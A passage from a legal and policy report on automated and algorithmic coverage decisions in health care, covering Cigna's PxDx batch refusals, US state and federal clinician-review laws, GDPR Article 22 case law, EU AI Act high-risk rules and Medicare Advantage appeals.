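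Replacing Idaho's assessment tool has taken far longer than planned. The parties hoped for a new tool within two years, and Winmill later set a deadline of June 2022, which Idaho missed. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the state in civil contempt. CMS had wanted Idaho to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time, and the state had put off the new one instead of seeking money to run both or asking the court for an extension. But Winmill called whether Idaho had substantially complied "a close call" and ordered the state only to pay the class lawyers' monitoring fees for a year. After 13 years on the case, he conceded that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements meant to reform whole state departments.

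By January 2026 the state was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). Lawmakers then cut payments to providers of residential support by $21.8 million for the year beginning in July. News From The States reports that some argued part of an earlier raise had been meant for the budget tool that never arrived. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *What's New* lists a final recommendation on an assessment tool in February 2026 and a pilot in October.

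A challenge to rule-making can also protect people who never sued, because it contests the rule that applies to everyone. It suits choices that no individual hearing can examine. In Nebraska, for example, consultants offered to adjust the state's eligibility algorithm so that a smaller share of current recipients would qualify. That is a decision about how much care to fund, and the public should be able to comment on it. But a procedural victory may not keep a formula from returning. In Arkansas, the department could use the same one again once it had followed a lawful procedure.

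In 2018 Missouri published a draft of a new eligibility algorithm, and lawyers, home care providers and researchers tested it before it took effect. They projected that more than half of current recipients would lose their benefits. After they took this projection to the state agency, the final version removed far fewer people, though some who had received care for years still lost it.

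## US laws that require a clinician to decide

Unlike Idaho's participants, privately insured patients generally cannot sue over due process, so they must rely on their plans' terms and on statutes. Many states require a physician to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023, reporting about the insurer Cigna raised the question of how much review a physician must do to comply.

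### Refusals signed in batches

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The program uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to check claims against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim pairs a test with a diagnosis for which the list doesn't include it, the program marks the claim for refusal and a Cigna medical director signs the refusal.

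According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused about 121,000. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 refusals took ten seconds.

Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to refuse them in the usual way, because having a nurse and then a physician read the file could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx made refusing claims cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. The saving was about $135 per refusal, less than a conventional review would have cost.

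Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

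Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine tests. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement saying that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", that most patients owe nothing extra after a refusal, and that no patient goes without care, because the review happens after treatment. Alan Muney, who led the team that developed PxDx, said it targeted care that Cigna considered unneeded or harmful and had a right to refuse.

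The point about timing is fair, but a patient who receives an unexpected bill may skip the next test. A list that a computer applies to claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, even if it is not AI, so a law that covers only AI might not apply to PxDx.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their policies promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to make the decisions. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In his view, an insurer breaks the promise if an algorithm decides and the director only "pushes the button".

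Drozd also applied an older California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. The patients alleged that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, and he reasoned that a doctor working that fast cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage he had to assume that the allegations were true, and no court has yet found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

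Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx for lack of evidence that Cigna had used it on them. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx refusal comes with a separate letter and that no such letter existed for these three. The three suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the program but could not prove it. Patients who don't know whether software reviewed their insurance claims will struggle to enforce a law about such software.

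Two named plaintiffs remain after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) in August. On October 30, 2026, they asked to represent a class of 3 million Cigna members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes a deadline of January 11, 2027, for Cigna's opposition. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and Cigna's witnesses are giving evidence once for both cases.

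### The federal rule for Medicare Advantage

A federal rule has governed Medicare Advantage coverage decisions since January 1, 2024, according to Reed Smith (2024). It applies whatever tool a plan uses. A plan must generally follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. It may add its own only where Medicare's are not fully established, and must publish those criteria and show that they are based on evidence and do more good than harm (Whiteford, Taylor & Preston's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations*).

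The plan must also consider each patient's circumstances and have a qualified professional review a medical-necessity refusal before issuing it.

On February 6, 2024, CMS answered plans' questions about how the rule applies to software. An algorithm may "assist" a plan in making a coverage decision, but the plan is responsible for ensuring that the algorithm complies with the rules, as the Heart Rhythm Society (2024) reported. For example, a plan may not use AI to decide whether to cover a hospital admission without considering factors specific to the patient, according to the AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals.

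The requirement to consider individual circumstances helps patients more than the requirement of professional review. A plan breaks the rule if a physician signs a refusal when no one has considered the patient's notes. But the rule sets no minimum time for the review, and it does not stop the physician from seeing the software's recommendation before opening the file. The parties in the Lokken lawsuit over nH Predict dispute what happened between the forecast and the signature.

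In late 2024, CMS proposed an explicit AI provision that would have required plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system was involved. CMS left the provision out of its April 2025 final rule, though that rule confirmed that patients can appeal refusals made while they are still receiving care. The existing 2024 requirements remained in place. In *Understanding Your Rights*, a patient guide updated in March, Devendorf (2026) still says that a clinician must review a refusal.

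### California's SB 1120

California enacted SB 1120 on September 28, 2024 (CalMatters' *SB 1120* (2024)). A hearing analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), warned that AI can reinforce human bias and hide it behind apparent neutrality. The law amends both the older statute that Drozd applied to PxDx and a parallel section of the state's insurance code. It covers "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies even to insurers' software that is not AI (California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024)).

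Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. Automatic approval is probably lawful, because the ban on software mentions only denials, delays and modifications, and another clause lets a plan's ordinary staff approve requests. Read literally, though, the rule on who may determine medical necessity would require a clinician for approvals too.

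The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The software must use the patient's own clinical information where applicable, and may not base its result solely on data about a group. A forecast based only on earlier patients' stays would break that rule, but one that also used the patient's record might not.

**Inspection.** State regulators may inspect the software for audits and compliance reviews. The insurer must periodically review how well the software performs and revise it. The insurer must also describe the software's use and oversight in written policies, which patients, providers and the public can request. The law does not require a refusal letter to mention software.

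The older statute already set deadlines for these decisions. Once an insurer has the information it needs, it has five business days to decide an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one and 30 days if the patient has already had the care. In October 2025, the governor vetoed a bill to shorten the limits for prior authorization, warning that shorter limits might increase refusals and force decisions based on incomplete information, according to the California Legislature's *AB 512*.

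The older statute also requires refusal letters to explain the decision clearly and give the criteria and clinical reasons. The treating provider must receive the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. This information could have helped Glennette Kell, who says UnitedHealth never gave her a doctor's name.

The regulator may impose an administrative penalty for each failure to comply, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The section does not set the amounts. A willful violation by a health plan is a crime. The section does not expressly allow patients to sue, but the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on it in a claim under California's law against unfair business practices.

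### Four other states

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own laws in 2025, and the Arizona and Nebraska laws took effect in 2026. Texas restricts software the most, and Nebraska requires the widest disclosure.

| Law | Part software may play | Actions covered | Who learns that software was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | May inform a clinician, who must decide | Refusals, delays, changes | Regulators, and anyone who requests the insurer's policies |
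| Arizona HB 2175 | May not be the only source the medical director relies on | Refusals | No specific duty |
| Maryland HB 820 | May inform a clinician but not replace one | Refusals, delays, changes | The regulator, through reports on refusals |
| Nebraska LB 77 | May not be the sole basis | Refusals, delays, changes | The regulator, providers, patients and the public |
| Texas SB 815 | May not make a refusal "wholly or partly"; administrative support and fraud detection are allowed | Refusals | The regulator, if it audits |

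The "sole basis" wording is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can point to anything else that contributed to the decision. Arizona strengthens it by requiring the medical director to review each case individually and exercise independent medical judgment.

A law that covers only refusals may well apply to reductions too, because an insurer that approves ten of 20 requested therapy visits has refused the other ten. Delay is a larger gap. In the WISeR pilot, one request went unanswered for 83 days without anyone refusing it. If software had sent that request to the back of a queue, a law limited to refusals would not have helped. California, Maryland and Nebraska at least name delay in their laws as something to control.

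Patients can learn from Nebraska's public disclosure that an insurer uses algorithms, but not whether one affected a particular claim. The three plaintiffs who could not link their refusals to PxDx would have needed notice in their own refusal letters of whether it was used.

### Batch signing and the two-minute review

If ProPublica's account is accurate, batch signing would violate California's law, because the doctors never opened the records that the law now requires them to consider. The law also expressly covers reviews after treatment. Signing 50 refusals in ten seconds would be just as hard to reconcile with Arizona's requirement of individual review and Texas's ban on even partial use of software. In Maryland, insurers would have to explain how the program had not replaced the clinician.

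Nebraska's wording is the most open to dispute. An insurer could claim that the doctor's approval was a second basis for each refusal. A court could answer, as Drozd did about Cigna's policies, that pressing a button is not a medical decision. But his ruling interpreted different words and does not bind a court in Nebraska. The federal rule would prohibit the practice in a Medicare Advantage plan, because nobody considers the patient's circumstances.

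A reviewer who has the full record, reads for two minutes and signs the refusal that the software recommended has probably complied with Nebraska's law. The same review may also satisfy the laws in California and Maryland and the federal rule, if the reviewer looked at the required information. Arizona requires independent judgment, and it is impossible to tell from the signature or the two minutes whether the reviewer exercised it.

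Texas law might prohibit the refusal even if the reviewer spent an hour on the case, because the software's recommendation could have been part of the decision. If the software only gathered the records and highlighted passages, the insurer could call that administrative support. But the experiments on diagnosis suggest that a selective summary can influence a reviewer without recommending anything.

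None of these laws distinguishes between reviewing a blood test and reviewing a long nursing home stay. Two minutes may be plenty for a physician to review van Terheyden's blood test, since the physician could see the result and the reason for ordering it, but it would rarely be enough for a three-week nursing home stay with daily therapy notes.

### Whether a required clinician really judges

Critics object that requiring a clinician's name on a refusal does not ensure that the clinician thinks about the case. Stanford Health Policy reports concerns that insurers' reviewers lack the time, expertise and incentives to check an AI's recommendations, and that a recommendation is hard to challenge without knowing the reasons for it. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who took the time to read the files would have looked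 slow.

The requirement can still help patients by making refusals more expensive. At two minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 10,000 hours, about two months of full-time work for 30 doctors. A conventional review costs a few hundred dollars, so Cigna would have lost money by refusing the $135 nerve test claims and would probably have gone back to paying them.

Muney regards that extra expense as waste, because it adds to the cost of medicine and some of the refused tests are unnecessary. The objection has merit for a test that almost never helps patients with a given diagnosis. An insurer could still exclude such a test in its policy, where patients and doctors could see and dispute the exclusion.

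Audits are the most direct way to find out whether clinicians exercise judgment. California, Maryland and Texas let regulators inspect the software, but an inspector who examined only the software would learn little about PxDx, because its list may have worked exactly as Cigna intended. The inspector would also need the reviewers' logs. An average of 1.2 seconds per case is strong evidence of batch signing. If the average were two minutes, the inspector would need to check which records the reviewers opened.

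Workload limits would address reviewers' lack of time. None of the five state laws caps the number of files a reviewer may handle or sets a minimum time for each. A single minimum would be too long for some claims and too short for others, and a reviewer could leave a file open until the time had passed. A cap that varied with the type of care would be harder to evade, but to set one, a regulator would need data on how long careful reviews take.

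Published reversal rates can show which insurers often reverse their refusals on appeal. California has taken a step toward publishing results with *SB 306*, which requires health plans to report how often they approve or modify prior authorization requests. But if patients appealed only 5% of 300,000 refusals, the other 285,000 would remain untested. An insurer could also lower its published reversal rate by contesting appeals more aggressively.

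A regulator could avoid this problem by having independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. With 400 cases, it could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points, apart from cases on which careful clinicians disagree. This would measure the quality of the decisions directly, without the regulator needing to know what the original reviewer was thinking.

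### Plans that state law cannot reach

Two people with the same Cigna card can have different rights, depending on how their employers provide coverage. Some employers buy insurance from Cigna, while others pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire Cigna only to process the claims. States generally cannot apply their insurance laws to the second kind of plan, called a self-funded plan, which covers most US workers who have health coverage through an employer.

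The reason is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law that overrides state laws relating to employee benefit plans, except those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that California's clinician requirement regulates insurance. It applies to insurers and changes the terms they may offer, since Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets someone or something other than a clinician decide. But ERISA does not let states treat self-funded plans as insurers, so the exception does not cover them.

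Workers in self-funded plans still have some protection. Federal rules require the plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a refusal based on medical judgment, but not before it first refuses care. If the plan's documents say that a medical director will decide, a worker can also sue to enforce that term, as the plaintiffs are doing against Cigna. An employer could avoid such a suit by removing the term.

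States also have little power over Medicare Advantage, because federal standards displace state law on almost everything except licensing and solvency. Under California's statute, an insurer may not stop ongoing care until it has told the treating provider and the provider has agreed to a care plan for the patient's needs. That rule would help the 81-year-old woman with the broken hip, whose coverage ends on day 17, if it applied to her Medicare Advantage plan. SB 1120 applies to private plans in California's Medicaid program only if the state gets any federal approval it needs and does not put federal funding at risk.

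### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposal asking Congress to set a national standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order listed child safety, but not health insurance, among the subjects the proposal should leave to the states.

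An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force would have to persuade a court that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Congress could override these laws, but states have regulated insurance for more than a century, and a 1945 federal statute generally protects that regulation from acts of Congress that do not specifically relate to insurance. If Congress banned state AI laws without addressing insurance directly, the ban would likely lead to a dispute over whether it covered SB 1120.

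How much a federal ban would affect each state depends partly on how the state wrote its law. A ban could remove the provisions in California, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas that single out algorithms. It would have less effect on Arizona's requirement that a medical director judge each refusal independently, which applies whether a program or a nurse made the recommendation. California's older clinician requirement does not mention software either, and Drozd has already found that it could apply to PxDx.

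## European rights to human review and explanation

An American patient's protection against automated refusals depends on the state, the employer and the type of plan, while in the European Union two laws apply in all 27 member states. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, governs how companies and public bodies use personal data, and its Article 22 restricts decisions that computers make alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. Its main rules for software that controls access to care do not apply yet.

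### Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, breaks the rule into three conditions, all of which must hold:

- There is a decision about the person.
- It is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as health or performance at work.
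- It has legal effects for the person or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

Nothing in these conditions requires AI. A fixed formula like the one Arkansas used to allocate home care hours would count as automated processing.

The court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organization can break it even if nobody objects. An automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

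An automated decision may be based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An insurer therefore cannot justify an automated decision based on a diagnosis by the insurance contract alone. In practice, a public agency needs such a law. It would have trouble relying on consent, because a patient who must agree or go without nursing is hardly free to refuse.

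Article 22 does not define human intervention. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities called for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and warned organizations against using a token reviewer to avoid the rule.

### SCHUFA: a score as the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. UnitedHealth similarly describes nH Predict as a support tool.

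The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Scoring a person is profiling, so the calculation was automated. On the score's effects, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan.

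The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would be unable to get the explanation she was entitled to. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

*CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, by Lölfing and Boardman, states the ruling's general lesson in its title. The court did not set a percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. It also did not hold that SCHUFA's scoring was illegal, because the German court still had to examine whether national law validly authorized it.

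### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The agency told her only that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

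The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, however complex the calculation. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is one of the three kinds of explanation at issue in the Arkansas and Idaho cases. The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, so she needs it before she does so.

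An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more:

- the personal data used
- the formula
- the value assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges of data that receive the same value
- a list of scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers

The last item would have let her check whether the agency had told the truth. The Court of Justice put more weight on whether she could understand the explanation. That is sensible for most people, but a short, clear explanation can also be false, and CK had already received one that did not match her result. Under the court's ruling, she can obtain the profile the agency actually sent to the phone company, check her recorded data and require the agency to explain the discrepancy, but she still cannot test the weights.

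An agency that claims a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Under this approach, the company that published Idaho's assessment manual could still argue for secrecy, but it would have to let an authority or court read the manual.

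### How far the credit cases carry over to care

Some of the conditions are easier to meet in health care than in credit. The GDPR's definition of profiling explicitly mentions health. Losing a daily visit from a nurse is also more serious than losing a €10 phone contract, so the effect of a score that cuts nursing hours should easily count as significant.

It is harder to show that such a score is solely automated if a nurse visited the patient and entered the answers. An agency could argue that the software only adds up a professional's judgments. The patient has the better argument, because a nurse who records that a man cannot stand unaided has not decided how many hours of help he should get. The formula determines the hours by weighting the nurse's answers. However, neither credit case involved this kind of professional assessment.

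Next, the patient would have to show that the agency draws strongly on the score. A high rate of agreement is good evidence but not proof, so the patient might also need records of how the nurses work, like those the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case are seeking.

SCHUFA calculated the score and a separate lender used it, and much of the court's reasoning about the gap in protection depends on that separation. The reasoning would fit a company like naviHealth that supplies forecasts to an unrelated insurer. The comparison is weakest when one agency both runs the software and makes the decision, because that agency has the information and cannot send the patient elsewhere for it.

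A court might then decline to apply SCHUFA and instead ask whether the nurse's confirmation was a real decision or a formality. The patient could still win, because the Court of Justice refused to read Article 22 in a way that made it easy to circumvent, and an agency could easily circumvent it if one signature were enough.

The ruling on explanations is easier to apply to health care, because the right it interprets covers automated decisions in every sector. But patients are certain to have that right only if the decision falls under Article 22. A patient could therefore have less right to an explanation of the score if a nurse genuinely exercised judgment than if the nurse simply accepted the score.

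### Which health care software is high-risk

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists uses that put a system in that class. Three of these uses concern health care, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

| Use of an AI system | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| A public authority, or someone acting for it, evaluates eligibility for essential health care or grants, reduces or withdraws it | Yes, point 5(a) |
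| A health insurer assesses a person's risk or sets a premium | Yes, point 5(c) |
| An emergency service ranks calls, or a hospital triages emergency patients | Yes, point 5(d), whether the hospital is public or private |
| A private insurer decides whether to pay for its own customer's treatment | Probably not |

The draft gives software that distributes limited home care hours as an example of a high-risk system. Under the draft, eligibility includes the level of a benefit, so a system that only reduces someone's hours is also covered. Another example is software that selects health care applications for in-depth examination by an outside body, even if a case handler makes the referral. This resembles using a length-of-stay forecast to schedule a review. Software that only assigns files to employees is not high-risk under this entry.

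The last row of the table leaves a large gap. The entry on public services does not cover private insurers acting on their own behalf, and the entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing. If a private European insurer used a tool like nH Predict to end payment for a nursing home stay, the high-risk rules would probably not apply, but Article 22 of the GDPR still could.

Some insurers are hard to classify. The draft uses a definition of public authority from earlier EU case law, which includes private bodies that perform a public service with special legal powers. A sickness fund set up under public law should therefore be covered, and a company selling optional private insurance should not. A private company that administers compulsory insurance may or may not be covered, depending on its powers and on whether it acts for the state.

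The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) make clear that the software must also be an AI system. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A points table written by officials would probably fall outside it. Australia's home care formula, whose weights were estimated from earlier cases, would be harder to classify.

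The Commission presented both drafts on May 19, 2026. They are not binding, and the final versions will not be either, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### Oversight, logs and the right to an explanation

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the EU AI Act with the 2026 amendments marked. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

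Australia's assessors would not meet that standard, because they lack the authority to replace the algorithm's result. But a nurse who has that authority and never uses it could satisfy the wording of both articles. The experiments with planted errors suggest that awareness of automation bias is not enough to prevent it.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and the organization using one must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The logs should help show which version of the software ran and when. They may not record whether the nurse read the file or why she agreed, so they are not a full audit trail. Six months is also short for a dispute, given that CK's lasted more than five years.

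The organization must monitor how a high-risk system performs and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. A public body must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. This assessment could reveal, before anyone in a group loses care, that the software treats the whole group badly.

Article 86, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, gives people the right to ask the organization that made a decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The accompanying recital, reproduced by Springlex, adds that the explanation should help people exercise their rights. Article 86 does not itself entitle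 them to a new decision or a human review.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If a diagnostic tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, Article 86 gives patients no right to an explanation of its part in their treatment.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a nurse really makes the decision, but human involvement does not change a system's high-risk classification under the AI Act, as Addleshaw Goddard notes. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so it can help a patient whose nurse used her own judgment. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a patient covered by Article 22 would rely on the GDPR's right to an explanation instead.

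### When the AI Act applies

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The Act's general starting date, which includes Article 86 |
| December 2, 2027 | Classification, oversight, logging and users' duties for Annex III systems |
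| August 2, 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The right in Article 86 formally exists already, because the amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A patient could argue that Annex III already identifies these systems, while an agency could answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. The agency's reading seems stronger, so patients would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

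Older systems have longer to comply. If a developer first sells a model before December 2, 2027, and does not significantly change its design, a public agency using it has until August 2030. The amendment's recitals extend this grace period to later copies of the same model, so an agency could buy one in 2029 and still have until August 2030. The amended text sets no deadline for a private hospital's older triage system if its design is unchanged.

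### A score that a nurse almost always confirms

In a hypothetical case, a regional public agency pays for home nursing. A nurse visits each applicant and records the findings, which machine-learning software uses to calculate weekly hours of care. Nurses can change the number but confirm it in 980 of 1,000 files. A 79-year-old man comes home from the hospital needing two one-hour visits a day for a leg wound and insulin injections. The software gives him 6 hours a week instead of the 14 he needs, and the nurse confirms it.

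The finding in SCHUFA was about what happened after *low* scores, so the 98% figure alone doesn't settle whether the score is the decision. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants received low scores. If all 20 of the nurses' changes helped people in that group, the nurses departed from one low score in five, and the agency could plausibly say that the nurses decide. If all 20 changes instead took hours away from people with high scores, the nurses confirmed every low score, and a court would have good grounds to treat the score as the decision.

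In the second situation, the agency needs a law that authorizes automated decisions based on health data and provides safeguards. Without one, the scoring is illegal. Even then, the GDPR would not entitle the man to 14 hours of nursing, because it governs how the agency decides and not how much care it owes him.

He would send most of his requests to the agency. The software company would owe him an explanation under the GDPR if it calculated scores for its own purposes and sent them to the agency, as SCHUFA does for lenders, but not if it only ran the software on the agency's instructions.

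| What he can ask for | When he has the right | From whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data recorded about him | Always | Agency | One month, or up to three |
| An explanation of how the score was reached | If the score counts as an automated decision | Agency, or the company if it acts like SCHUFA | One month, or up to three |
| Human review and a chance to contest the result | If the score counts as an automated decision | Agency | One month, or up to three, to say what it has done |
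| An explanation of the software's role | If the nurse really decided, and probably only once the high-risk rules apply | Agency | None stated |
| An investigation under the AI Act | If he has grounds to suspect a violation | The national market surveillance authority | None stated |

The recorded data may be the most useful thing he can get, because he can ask the agency to correct any mistakes in them. He can use the explanation to check whether a correction would restore his 14 hours.

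Article 12 of the GDPR requires the agency to respond to his request without undue delay and within one month. The agency can add two months if requests are complex or numerous. He is 8 hours short each week, so he would lose about 34 hours of nursing in a one-month wait and about 104 in a three-month wait. Even then, the agency would only have to tell him what action it had taken on his request.

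Going to a regulator or court could take much longer. OQ complained to the German data protection authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. CK won a final judgment in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled in 2025.

Neither EU law sets a deadline short enough to help a man who needs insulin tomorrow, and neither requires the agency to pay for the extra hours while it reconsiders. He has to rely on national law for both. In Germany, for example, a social court can issue an interim order in a dispute over benefits, so his lawyer would probably seek one before asking for an explanation.

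## Appeals in Medicare Advantage: speed, use and results

Unlike EU law, US law sets a deadline short enough to help people in Medicare Advantage plans who need care within a week. They can also appeal before treatment, though few do. Patients in the WISeR pilot cannot formally appeal until after treatment.

### The appeal ladder

Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had seven days to answer a standard request for prior authorization. They have 72 hours if a longer wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover function. A refusal can go through five levels of appeal. Medicare's patient guide, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, and CMS's *Medicare Managed Care* chart give these limits for care that the patient has not yet received:

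| Level | Who decides | What the patient must do | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconsideration | The plan | Ask within 65 days and say why she disagrees | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| 2. Independent review | A contractor working for Medicare | Nothing, because the plan must forward the file | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| 3. Hearing | An administrative law judge | Ask within 60 days, with at least $200 in dispute | No legal limit |
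| 4. Medicare Appeals Council | The council | Ask within 60 days and explain what the judge got wrong | No legal limit |
| 5. Federal court | A judge | Ask within 60 days, with at least $1,960 in dispute | No fixed limit |

The patient's doctor can file the first appeal for her. The plan must answer within 72 hours if the doctor says that waiting may seriously jeopardize her health. If she requests a fast answer without a doctor's support, the plan decides whether her case is urgent.

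C2C Innovative Solutions replaced Maximus as the independent reviewer on May 1, 2026, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. C2C can reconsider whether the patient needs the care, while Australia's reviewers can apparently correct only the assessor's answers.

If the plan and the contractor use all the time allowed, a standard dispute takes 67 days to get through independent review, and an urgent one takes nine. These totals exclude the time the patient needs to file and any extensions, which can add up to 14 days per level. After independent review, the wait is open-ended. Frances Walter, whose nursing home coverage ended on day 17, waited more than a year for a judge.

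The plan generally does not have to pay for care it has refused while the patient appeals, so she can wait, pay for it herself or accept something cheaper. She may have to keep waiting even if she wins before an administrative law judge, because the federal regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets a plan that takes the judge's decision to the Appeals Council hold off providing the care until the council rules.

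### Fast appeals when nursing home coverage ends

A patient already in a nursing home can appeal more quickly when her plan decides to stop paying. CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review* explains that a timely request goes to an outside reviewer under contract with CMS instead of the plan. In 29 states that reviewer is Acentra Health.

The 81-year-old woman with the broken hip received her notice on day 15, and her coverage ends on day 17. Her appeal would go like this:

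1. **Day 16, by noon.** She or her son telephones the reviewer. She may send evidence but does not have to.
2. **Day 16, by close of business.** The plan sends its records to the reviewer and a detailed explanation to her. The explanation must cite the coverage rule and the facts about her that the plan relied on. She can also ask for copies of everything the plan sent.
3. **Day 17, by close of business.** The reviewer, who must first ask for her views, decides.

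The plan has to prove that ending coverage is correct. If its records arrive late, it pays for the extra days. The detailed notice gives the patient the kind of individual explanation that Idaho's participants had to sue for, but she gets it only after she has appealed.

Her coverage does not automatically continue during the appeal. If she wins, the plan keeps paying. If she loses, she owes for any days after day 17, which should be few if everyone is on time. The reviewer must also accept a late request, but then the reviewer has no fixed deadline and she loses the protection against the plan's delays. The standard notices have mentioned this right since January 2025, according to *New NOMNC and DENC Notices Effective January 1*.

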